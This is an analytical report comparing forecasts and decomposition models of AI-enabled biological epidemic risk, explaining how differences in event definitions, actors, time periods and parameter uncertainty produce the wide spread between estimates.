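# Why estimates of AI-enabled biological risk differ by orders of magnitude

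## What is being estimated, and how far apart are the answers?

AI-bio risk is the risk that artificial intelligence systems contribute to large-scale harm from biological agents. Most of the discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can explain laboratory methods and suggest why an experiment failed. A smaller part concerns specialised tools that researchers train on protein or DNA data. Biosecurity specialists debated deliberate epidemics long before either existed. In recent years, forecasters and policy researchers have estimated this risk numerically, usually by giving the probability that people cause a deadly epidemic in a given year and then the amount by which some AI capability would raise that probability.

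Estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, even among people who answer the same question in the same survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how accurately people predict, asked 30 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median answer of 0.3%. A quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less, and a quarter answered 1% or more.

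Those two quartiles differ by a factor of 200, which is more than two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Half of the panel gave answers at or beyond them, so the most distant answers are even further apart. Such an outbreak would happen about once a century at a constant 1% a year, and about once in 20,000 years at 0.005%.

### What the numbers measure

Small annual probabilities add up, so 0.3% a year comes to about 3% over a decade if nothing changes. Some authors instead give expected deaths, which are the probability of an epidemic multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For an outbreak of exactly 100,000 deaths, the FRI panel's lower quartile works out to 5 expected deaths a year and its upper quartile to 1,000 (own arithmetic). No actual year would have either number of deaths, because nearly all years would pass without such an outbreak and one bad year would account for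 all the deaths.

Estimates that involve AI usually come in pairs. The baseline risk is the estimated risk without the AI capability in question, and the AI-conditional risk is the estimated risk if AI has that capability. Uplift is a separate measure of how much more successful a person is at a task with AI than with other tools, such as the internet. If novices with a chatbot finished a laboratory task twice as often as novices without one, the risk of an epidemic would not necessarily double, because the task is only one of the steps needed to cause an epidemic.

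*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes those stages as a chain in which someone forms a malicious or reckless intention, arrives at a biological idea, turns the idea into data and the data into a living agent, grows and tests the agent, and releases it. Nearly every estimate uses two quantities, one from each end of this chain. The attempt rate is the share of a group that would seriously try to make such a weapon in a given year. The take-off probability is the chance that a released pathogen causes an epidemic above the stated death threshold.

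The wet-lab barrier comes in the middle of the chain. It is the difficulty of making biological procedures work by hand in a laboratory, as opposed to knowing about them. Much of that difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and mentoring and that written instructions do not fully convey. One of the main disputes is whether a chatbot can substitute for a mentor.

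The size of the harm depends on the agent. A pandemic-capable pathogen could keep spreading from person to person after release. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed people without starting an epidemic, so *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, excludes attacks of that kind from its count.

### Direct judgement and multiplication

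Researchers produce these probabilities in two ways. The first is direct judgement, in which a forecaster weighs whatever evidence seems relevant and names a probability for the final event, as FRI's respondents did. The forecaster can allow for considerations that nobody has modelled, and tournaments show which people have been accurate on other subjects. But forecasters get almost no feedback on deliberate epidemics from which to learn. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, as saying that checking forecasts of very rare events against the past does little to improve them. He also cites a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Such a figure depends heavily on how large an attack must be to count.

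A direct judgement can also come without stated reasons. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers asked for probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens without written rationales, because they feared the arguments might contain hazardous information. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 0.01%, and the biorisk experts' median was 1%. Readers have no written arguments that could explain this hundredfold gap.

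The other way is a decomposition model, which multiplies the quantities for each stage, from number of people to number of deaths. The general form in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is:

Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attacks per year, P is the probability that an attack succeeds at every stage, and H is the expected harm of a successful attack. P is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. If AI help doubles the chance of passing one stage and leaves the others unchanged, P doubles.

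Righetti's estimate is the product of six parameters: the number of people in a given group, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or practical obstacles would stop, the attempt rate, the take-off probability and the number of deaths.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a product is to its inputs. Suppose that 100,000 people have the ability and the means, that one in ten million of them makes an attempt in a given year, and that one attempt in five causes an epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then 100,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.2, or 0.2%. With a million deaths per epidemic, that gives 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the share making an attempt is instead one in a million, both results rise tenfold. The two assumptions correspond to one attempt per century and one per decade, and a few decades without an attempt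 would not decisively show which is right.

Uncertainty also multiplies, so fairly modest doubt about each factor can produce a final range of about two orders of magnitude. Suppose an author thinks each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine in each direction, an 81-fold range. If all four errors point the same way, the product is off by a factor of 81 in that direction alone (own arithmetic).

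Decomposition still requires judgement, because people have to choose most of the stage values. Righetti drew his from historical cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. Decomposition helps two people who disagree find the factor on which they disagree, but a model covers only the routes its author included. People can also use similar models and still disagree. Righetti cites the political scientists Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached very different conclusions from similar models of nuclear terrorism.

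### FRI's study of July 2025

The most widely quoted figures on AI-bio risk come from direct judgement. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to a summary memo of the same title from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 27 of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. Most of the 46 held doctorates. FRI recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. People who attend such workshops probably take the subject more seriously than the average biologist, which may push the median estimates up.

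The respondents first forecast the 2028 risk unconditionally, then again for each of thirteen scenarios in which LLMs reached a particular result on some evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's unconditional forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Several other capabilities raised the forecast by similar amounts, and the superforecasters' answers resembled the experts'.

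Other scenarios dealt with practical success. In one, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. FRI then added two measures to the scenario. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models proprietary and guard them against jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and companies that make synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline. This estimate assumes safeguards that work roughly as described, so it isn't evidence of how well existing safeguards perform.

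All of these figures are medians, which hide most of the disagreement. FRI's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each one, but that interval measures how precisely 46 answers locate the middle opinion, and it can be narrow even when individuals disagree widely. In the panel of 77, the median was also 0.3%, yet the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. The effect of AI in the 2025 study is small by comparison, since the median forecast is five times as high if the VCT condition is met.

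Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives cannot consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving on that schedule, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3% (own arithmetic). The two figures are medians and need not come from the same person, but the experts' timelines are consistent with this limit, since most expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

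LLMs met some of the survey's capability conditions within months. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team as of April 2025. FRI also judged it likely that LLMs had met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

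The conditions about non-experts require 10% or 50% of them to synthesise a virus in a laboratory, which neither of two relevant studies has shown. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) contains evidence that people with limited training in biology can reach or exceed expert level with LLM help, but on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory trial around which FRI surveyed its 77 respondents, access to LLMs from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant advantage, though those models are now more than a year old.

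The VCT condition has been met since the spring of 2025, but the experts' 1.5% forecast for 2028 is best read as a record of what one group thought the VCT result would mean, not as a current estimate. FRI began the later survey in August 2025 or afterwards, when o3's result was already public, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels differed in make-up and the later question also counted economic damage. Still, people may react more strongly to a test result they imagine in advance than to one that has already happened.

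### The main published estimates

Decomposition has produced figures similar to FRI's. Righetti's model gives a 0.15% annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone actor or very small group, and about 1% if AI gives substantial help with laboratory work and planning. His 11 reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) gave somewhat lower median estimates.

A much higher figure circulated in the summer of 2026. It comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which panelists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm at 12% with mitigation efforts and more than 20% without them. Spread evenly over four or five years, 12% would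 be about 3% a year (own arithmetic), ten times the FRI medians.

However, that number is not an estimate of AI-bio risk. The study has no separate category for biological weapons, and help with making one could fall under "weapons" or "dangerous capabilities". It also defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The study acknowledges that respondents may have pictured different routes to the same outcome.

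The last column of the table has two kinds of ranges. Quartiles show how much people disagree. A 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an estimate, shows how unsure an author or a typical reviewer is.

| Estimate | Event | Actor | Period | AI condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, 77 respondents | Outbreak with 100,000+ deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | None stated | Median 0.3%; quartiles 0.005% and 1% |
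| Williams and colleagues, experts | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Any human cause | 2028 | None stated | Median 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Same | Same | 2028 | LLMs match a top virology team on the VCT | Median 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Same | Same | 2028 | Half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | Median 1.25%; 0.4% with safeguards |
| Righetti, author | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths within three years | One to five people acting on their own | Per year | None | 0.15%; 90% interval 0.02% to 1.4% |
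| Righetti, author | Same | Same | Per year | Substantial AI help with laboratory work and planning | 1.0%; 90% interval 0.15% to 13% |
| Righetti, 11 reviewers | Same | Same | Per year | None, then the same AI help | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%), then 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* | Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | Not limited to one type | By 2100 | None stated | Superforecasters 0.8%; biorisk experts 3% |
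| *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* | Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | Not limited to one type | By 2100 | None stated | Superforecasters 0.01%; biorisk experts 1% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, from weapons of all kinds | Not limited to one type | By 2030 | AI-enabled by definition | 12% with mitigation; over 20% without |

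The baseline medians for a single year are close together, between 0.1% and 0.3%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were fully independent. Righetti was an author of both FRI's 2025 study and the GovAI report, FRI helped him run his survey of reviewers, and Bridget Williams worked on both FRI panels. The estimates also refer to different events, and Righetti's figure leaves out states, larger groups and accidents.

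### Researchers who give no number

Some of the literature gives no probability. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on LLMs and on biological AI tools and found it young, often speculative and weak in its methods. They object in particular to inferring a risk of attack from access to information. Access to information is an early stage in the chain leading to an attack. Later stages require materials, skill and laboratories, and they knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at those stages. On this view, an estimate of the total risk would give a false impression of knowledge, and they call instead for research on the whole chain.

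Their 2024 review relies on exercises with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Its conclusion that LLMs offered no meaningful advantage over the internet is now less convincing, given what novices have since achieved with newer models in computer-based tasks. The objection about the missing connection between stages remains stronger, because success in those tasks does not test the laboratory stages.

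Others accept the arithmetic but do not carry it out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contains the formula with N, P and H, but for biology it develops only P, the chance that an attack succeeds, and assigns no values to N, the number of attacks, or H, the harm from each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that many attempts to quantify AI risk stop at a model's benchmark score, which is not a measure of risk. It also describes a compromise that some researchers prefer, in which an assessor places a risk in a band spanning orders of magnitude instead of giving a precise probability.

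The reasons for putting a number on the risk are mainly practical. Officials and companies have to decide how much to spend on screening and safeguards, and they act on some view of the odds even if they never write it down. Others can at least challenge a written estimate factor by factor. But an estimate needs a clearly defined event, and "biorisk" is too vague to be one. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, said that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing."

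## How much of the gap comes from asking different questions?

The central estimates in the table above run from 0.01% to more than 20%, a more than 2,000-fold difference. But the lowest is for human extinction by 2100 and the highest is for a catastrophe from any AI-enabled weapon by 2030, so two people could each hold one of these views without disagreeing.

Estimates are only fairly comparable if they cover the same event, the same people causing it and the same period, and make the same assumptions about AI. Some conversions need only simple arithmetic, while others need an assumption that the published figures do not include. This section compares estimates as annual probabilities of FRI's event, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

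### Per year and per century

If the annual probability q stays constant, the probability of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. FRI's median of 0.3% a year comes to about 20% over 75 years (own arithmetic). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a chance of about 1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.034% a year (own arithmetic). Ord's annual probability is about a ninth of FRI's, although his 3.3% looks eleven times as high as their 0.3% when the time periods are ignored. A lower annual figure is to be expected, since Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, a far worse event than 100,000 deaths.

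Converting estimates to a common period narrows the gap much less when they already cover similar periods. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* lists six estimates of extinction or something close to it, ranging from Ord's 3.3% by 2120 to Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 estimate of 0.01% by 2115. Both cover about a century, so Ord's is about 330 times as high before and after conversion. The six estimates also cover slightly different outcomes. Ord's category includes permanent collapses that leave survivors, the forecasting site Metaculus asked about a population decline of more than 95%, and the XPT counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

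The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but forecasters expect it to change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives annual rates from the XPT forecasts for successive dates, using the question about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. For genetically engineered pathogens, the experts' implied annual risk is 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than in 2023–2030, which nearly doubles it, and it declines after 2050. Spreading a century-long estimate evenly across the years would therefore understate the risk these experts expect in the 2030s and 2040s. The error is about a factor of two, which matters for planning but explains little of a gap of two orders of magnitude.

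### From 10,000 deaths to extinction

Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, while FRI's threshold is 100,000. On his own assumptions, adjusting for this tenfold difference changes his estimate only slightly. He puts the deaths from an epidemic that takes off at 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. The bottom of that interval is the 5th percentile, so about 95% of the epidemics in his model would also pass FRI's threshold. His estimate of 0.15% a year would therefore fall to about 0.14% (this report's calculation).

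That small correction depends on his view of severity. Someone who thought that half of these epidemics would kill fewer than 100,000 people would instead cut the figure to 0.075%, but even then the threshold would account for no more than a factor of two.

Parry and colleagues counted economic damage as well as deaths, so a consistent person would give their event at least as high a probability as the event in FRI's 2025 study. The two medians were equal. This may be chance, since the panels differed, but it may also mean that the exact threshold has little effect on people's estimates.

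The XPT asked about engineered pathogens at several levels of severity, up to extinction, and its two groups' estimates move further apart as the severity rises. I calculated the last column of this table.

| Outcome from an engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Biorisk experts' median | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
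| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.75 |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

At the 10% level the groups are less than four times apart. The rest of the hundredfold gap over extinction comes from what they think happens beyond that level. Dividing the third row by the second gives the implied chance that a catastrophe on this scale goes on to end humanity, which is about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts (own arithmetic). These are ratios of medians, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, the groups clearly disagree much more about whether a very large epidemic could kill everybody than about how likely such an epidemic is.

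Converting an extinction estimate into an epidemic estimate requires an assumption about how often an epidemic would kill everyone. FRI's estimate for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, 0.3% a year or about 20% over 75 years, fits an extinction risk of 1% if roughly one such epidemic in 20 kills everyone, and a risk of 0.01% if one in 2,000 does (own arithmetic). Both shares are guesses, and no epidemic in history has come close to killing everyone. The experts' 1% and the superforecasters' 0.01% therefore don't show that the two groups disagree about epidemics with 100,000 deaths, let alone by a factor of a hundred.

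### Accidents, groups and states

FRI counts events with any human cause, while Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by five or fewer people. That limit excludes even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on the project.

The two estimates come from different sources, but a reader can subtract one from the other. If all human causes together give 0.3% a year and lone actors give 0.14% at the same threshold, accidents, larger groups and states account for the remaining 0.16% (own arithmetic). Righetti's 11 reviewers gave a median of 0.1% for lone actors, and the median for the six subject experts among them was 0.2%. Those figures leave between 0.1% and 0.2% for the other causes, before any correction for the threshold. On this reading, lone actors account for between a third and two thirds of the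 total risk.

The share of the risk attributed to lone actors looks high. States have had the money, staff and laboratories that lone actors lack, and accidents require no malicious intent. The XPT offers a rough check, because its forecasters estimated separately how many attacks with more than 100,000 deaths to expect from states and from non-state actors by 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 for states and 0.038 for non-state actors, or about 0.54% and 0.14% a year over the 28 years from 2022 (own arithmetic). The non-state figure matches Righetti's figure for lone actors, even though it also covers larger groups. The state figure is more than three times the risk left for all sources other than lone actors.

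The biorisk experts in the same tournament, however, gave a median of zero for both kinds of attack, which would leave the whole remainder to accidents. Many XPT participants doubted that states would see much use in a weapon they could not aim, but others thought it might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons.

Accidents alone could account for the remainder. The XPT's superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the experts expected 0.5. Both work out to roughly 2% a year. If one in ten of those escapes (an invented figure) reached 100,000 deaths, accidents would contribute about 0.2% a year (own arithmetic). The XPT counted outbreaks of disputed origin, such as Covid-19, as fractions of an event, so an outbreak that a panel considered 30% likely to have come from a laboratory would add 0.3.

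FRI's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% for lone actors are compatible only if states and larger groups contribute very little or accidents contribute less than the XPT's answers suggest. More likely, the two figures don't belong in the same sum. A typical FRI respondent may put lone actors well below 0.15%, and medians from separate panels need not add up as one person's probabilities must. Righetti's 90% interval for lone actors runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, or from a fifteenth of FRI's median to almost five times it. He also suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach a given capability, because he leaves out so many actors.

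The XPT's questions about catastrophe and extinction create another mismatch because they sort outbreaks by whether someone engineered the pathogen, not by who released it. If an unmodified virus escaped from a laboratory, FRI would count the outbreak as human-caused, while the XPT would group it with natural pandemics.

### Total risk and AI's addition

Righetti's estimate of the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% with AI. Someone could report this as a 1.0% risk, an increase of 0.85 percentage points, or a sevenfold increase. In expected deaths, the total is 14,000 a year, of which AI adds 12,000. All of these figures are correct, but comparing one author's total with another's estimate of AI's addition is a mistake.

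FRI's unconditional baseline already includes whatever each respondent expected AI to contribute by 2028, so comparing a conditional forecast with it understates how much the AI capability raises the risk. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if LLMs match the top virology team, and considers that capability 10% likely to arrive in time. The risk without the capability must then be about 0.17%, so the capability multiplies the risk by nine, whereas comparing 1.5% with 0.3% gives a factor of five (own arithmetic). Righetti's baseline excludes the AI help in question, so his ratio does not need this correction.

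Both of these AI figures also apply only if the capability exists. A reader who thinks AI has a 30% chance of meeting Righetti's conditions would expect it to add about 0.26 points, not 0.85 (own arithmetic).

Safeguards can change AI's apparent contribution more than any of the factors above. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median forecast of 1.25% for a scenario in which half of non-experts can synthesise influenza, and 0.4% for the same scenario with the two safeguards. The total forecast falls by a factor of three, but AI's addition to the 0.3% baseline falls nearly tenfold, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1 (own arithmetic). Two people who quote the same survey could therefore differ by an order of magnitude on how much risk AI adds because one assumes working safeguards. The 0.1 is imprecise, since mandatory screening of DNA orders would also stop some attackers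 who do not use AI.

According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the two measures also brought the risk close to baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts. Righetti's AI scenarios assume no new safeguards, so his 1.0% should be compared with FRI's 1.25%. These estimates are close, although Righetti's covers lone actors and FRI's covers every human cause. They also differ in the capabilities they assume. Righetti's laboratory condition is that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, while FRI's scenario requires AI to enable half of all non-experts.

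### One question, 200-fold apart

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the same event, with the same year, threshold and rule about accidents, so none of these conversions applies to their estimates. The lower quartile was still 0.005% and the upper quartile 1%.

Respondents who read the same question may still have made different assumptions, because it did not specify how capable AI would be in 2028 or which safeguards would exist. Suppose everyone in the top quarter assumed that AI would raise the risk fivefold, as the median expert in the 2025 study did for the virology test, and everyone in the bottom quarter assumed it would have no effect. Removing that difference would reduce the gap from 200-fold to 40-fold (own arithmetic).

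Some respondents may also have misread the questions. Righetti suspected this in the 2025 survey because some forecasts of how many people would attempt an attack seemed unreasonably high to him. A few confused respondents could give extreme answers, but they could not easily move the quartiles, since about 19 of the 77 respondents lie at or beyond each one.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents forecast the same event again, after learning the result of the laboratory trial and seeing one another's forecasts. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed notably. At least part of the original gap therefore came from respondents' beliefs about the world or their confidence in their own judgement, and rewording the question would not have removed that part.

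## Which parameters produce the spread when the question is the same?

Respondents in FRI's panel answered the same question, but there was still a 200-fold gap between quartiles. Each respondent gave a single probability, which doesn't show where their beliefs differed. Righetti's GovAI model of lone-actor attacks gives a value and a range for every stage, so readers can work out how much each stage adds to the uncertainty of the result.

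### The GovAI model

The model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × take-off probability × deaths per epidemic

Righetti does this separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called science graduates below), and a much larger group of other people, then adds the results. He counts only those who could pay for the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of a group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory without police interference. Operational success is the share of those people who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a controlled setting, such as setting up a laboratory and avoiding detection.

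The table gives his baseline values, without the AI capabilities he considers later, and his 90% intervals. The last row is own arithmetic.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 200 million (100 to 400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 0.05% (0.005% to 0.2%) |
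| Operational success | 65% (40% to 100%) | 26% (10% to 70%) | 26% (10% to 70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) |
| Take-off probability | 20% (10% to 40%) | Same | Same |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | Same | Same |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

Of the 150,000 biology PhDs, 20% could make the virus and 65% of those would succeed operationally, which leaves 19,500 people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the yearly chance of an attack from this group is 0.59%. Adding the other two groups raises the chance to 0.77%, or about one attack every 130 years. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, which matches the published result (own arithmetic).

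Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. They are far more likely to succeed in the laboratory, and Righetti also assumes they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try.

He used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the range around the result. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. For the yearly chance of an epidemic, the middle 90% of the results run from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold range. For deaths, he reports 2,000 a year with an interval from 146 to 35,000, a 240-fold range.

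The report is inconsistent about operational success. Its summary tables label this input as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of what the calculation requires. They also give the figure for the two larger groups as 33% in one place and 26% in another, while the text mentions 50% for novices. The surrounding argument shows that the input is meant to be a success rate, since it assumes PhDs would find the practical obstacles easier. Taking the label literally would still give a yearly risk of about 0.16%, but would reduce the share attributed to biology PhDs from 76% to 36% (own arithmetic), which would change whom a government should worry about.

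A web summary of Righetti's report gives the baseline as 0.1%, not 0.15%. That difference is also trivial compared with a 70-fold range.

### How the uncertainties combine

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe a quantity whose estimate could be several times too high or too low. The estimate is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The reviewers' survey used this distribution by default.

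Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the logarithms add as well, and the width of a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale is always 3.29 standard deviations. So the squared widths add:

W² = w₁² + w₂² + … + w₆²

Each w is the width of one input's interval in powers of ten, and W is the width of the product's interval. An interval from 0.03 to 3 covers a factor of 100, so its width is 2. Because the widths are squared, an input with a width of 2 contributes four times as much variance as one with a width of 1.

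The next table applies this to Righetti's intervals, on the assumption that all the inputs are lognormal and independent (own arithmetic, with shares rounded).

| Input | Biology PhDs: width | Share of variance | Science graduates: width | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 10% | 0.6 | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 1.0 | 10% | 1.6 | 21% |
| Operational success | 0.4 | 2% | 0.8 | 6% |
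| Attempt rate | 2.0 | 38% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Take-off probability | 0.6 | 3% | 0.6 | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.0 | 38% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Product of all six | 3.2 | | 3.5 | |

For biology PhDs, the attempt rate and the number of deaths together account for about three quarters of the variance. The product of the parameters has a range of about 1,750-fold. The number of biology PhDs is uncertain by a factor of ten, but learning it exactly would narrow that range only to about 1,200-fold. For science graduates, laboratory success matters about twice as much as it does for PhDs, because its interval covers a factor of 40.

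Uncertainty about the death toll adds to the spread only when the estimate is in deaths. When the estimate is the yearly chance of an epidemic, the attempt rate alone accounts for 61% of the variance for biology PhDs and 50% for science graduates. Laboratory success accounts for another 32% for science graduates. Righetti reaches a similar conclusion from his simulations, attributing the wide ranges to uncertainty about the attempt rate among biology PhDs and to the small chance of an extremely severe epidemic.

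These shares reflect one author's uncertainty and depend on the intervals he chose. If he had treated the attempt rate as uncertain by a factor of 10,000, it would have accounted for about 70% of the variance in deaths for either group. The take-off probability accounts for only 3% because his interval for it covers a factor of four. It can matter far more to the difference between two people's estimates, since respondents to FRI's 2025 survey split into two camps on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic is already known.

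The calculation also doesn't exactly reproduce the published ranges. With lognormal inputs, yearly deaths across all three groups would span a roughly 500-fold range, about twice as wide as the published one. His simulation probably used a narrower or differently shaped distribution for deaths, which would lower that input's share of the spread.

### Medians and means

The 2,000 deaths a year are the median of the simulated results. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, and for a skewed distribution the average can be much higher. For a lognormal estimate:

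mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

If the simulated results are lognormal, an interval from 146 to 35,000 implies that their natural logarithm has a standard deviation (σ) of about 1.67, which makes the mean four times the median. The same estimate could therefore be reported as 2,000 deaths a year, using the median, or about 8,000, using the mean (own arithmetic). A reader who multiplies the published 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gets a third figure, 3,750.

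Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk amounts to 100 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it amounts to 50,000. The median is 100 and the mean is 5,090. A government that wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should use the mean, because the less likely case accounts for almost all the expected deaths. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where the evidence is usually weakest.

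The mean and median also differ for probabilities. Under the lognormal assumption, the mean yearly chance of an epidemic in the GovAI model is roughly 0.35%, about 2.3 times the median (own arithmetic). A forecaster giving a single probability should in principle average over everything they are unsure about, so the mean is arguably the better figure to compare with FRI's median of 0.3%. The GovAI estimate for lone actors would then exceed FRI's estimate for all human causes, which is another reason not to subtract one from the other.

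Some of Righetti's central values seem to be medians and others means. A lognormal estimate with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so his 2.5 million is close to the mean. His attempt rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, is the median of its interval, and the mean would be 0.8 per million. The discrepancy over operational success may have the same cause, since an interval from 10% to 70% has a median of 26% and a mean of 32% (own arithmetic).

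### What the reviewers disagreed about

The 11 reviewers gave their answers in March and April 2025. Righetti chose the experts partly for their differing published views, and FRI recommended the superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in its earlier survey. Righetti advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task. Each gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every input and every group, saw the estimate the model implied, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

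The typical reviewer estimated 2,000 deaths a year, as he did, but with a wider interval of 100 to 68,000. The superforecasters' range for the attempt rate among science graduates was about three times as high as his. Both groups thought the take-off probability would differ between PhDs and less skilled attackers, whereas he used one value for everyone.

This agreement is weak evidence that the values are right. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. They also disagreed more than the median shows. Each reviewer gave ranges they considered 90% likely to contain the true value, but for several inputs one reviewer's range did not overlap another's, so at least one of the two was wrong. Some reviewers were either unlucky or too confident, and a reader who relied on only one of them would have had too narrow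 a range.

Uncertainty also grew with each stage. The typical interval covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people capable of an attack, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

### When one person is low on everything

The rule about squared widths assumes that the inputs are independent. That may be reasonable for the unknown facts, but it is less plausible for people's opinions. Someone who thinks virology is very hard to learn will probably also expect an amateur to fail at practical tasks outside the laboratory, and may expect few people to try something so difficult. Someone else may doubt that any of these barriers is high.

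For biology PhDs, the five inputs that determine the chance of an epidemic have widths of 1, 1, 0.4, 2 and 0.6 orders of magnitude. The result has a range of about 360-fold if opinions on the inputs are independent, and 100,000-fold if they are perfectly correlated, because the widths then add. A correlation of only 0.25 between every pair widens the range from 360-fold to about 2,200-fold (own arithmetic). Two people can therefore disagree fairly mildly about every stage and still be several orders of magnitude apart on the result.

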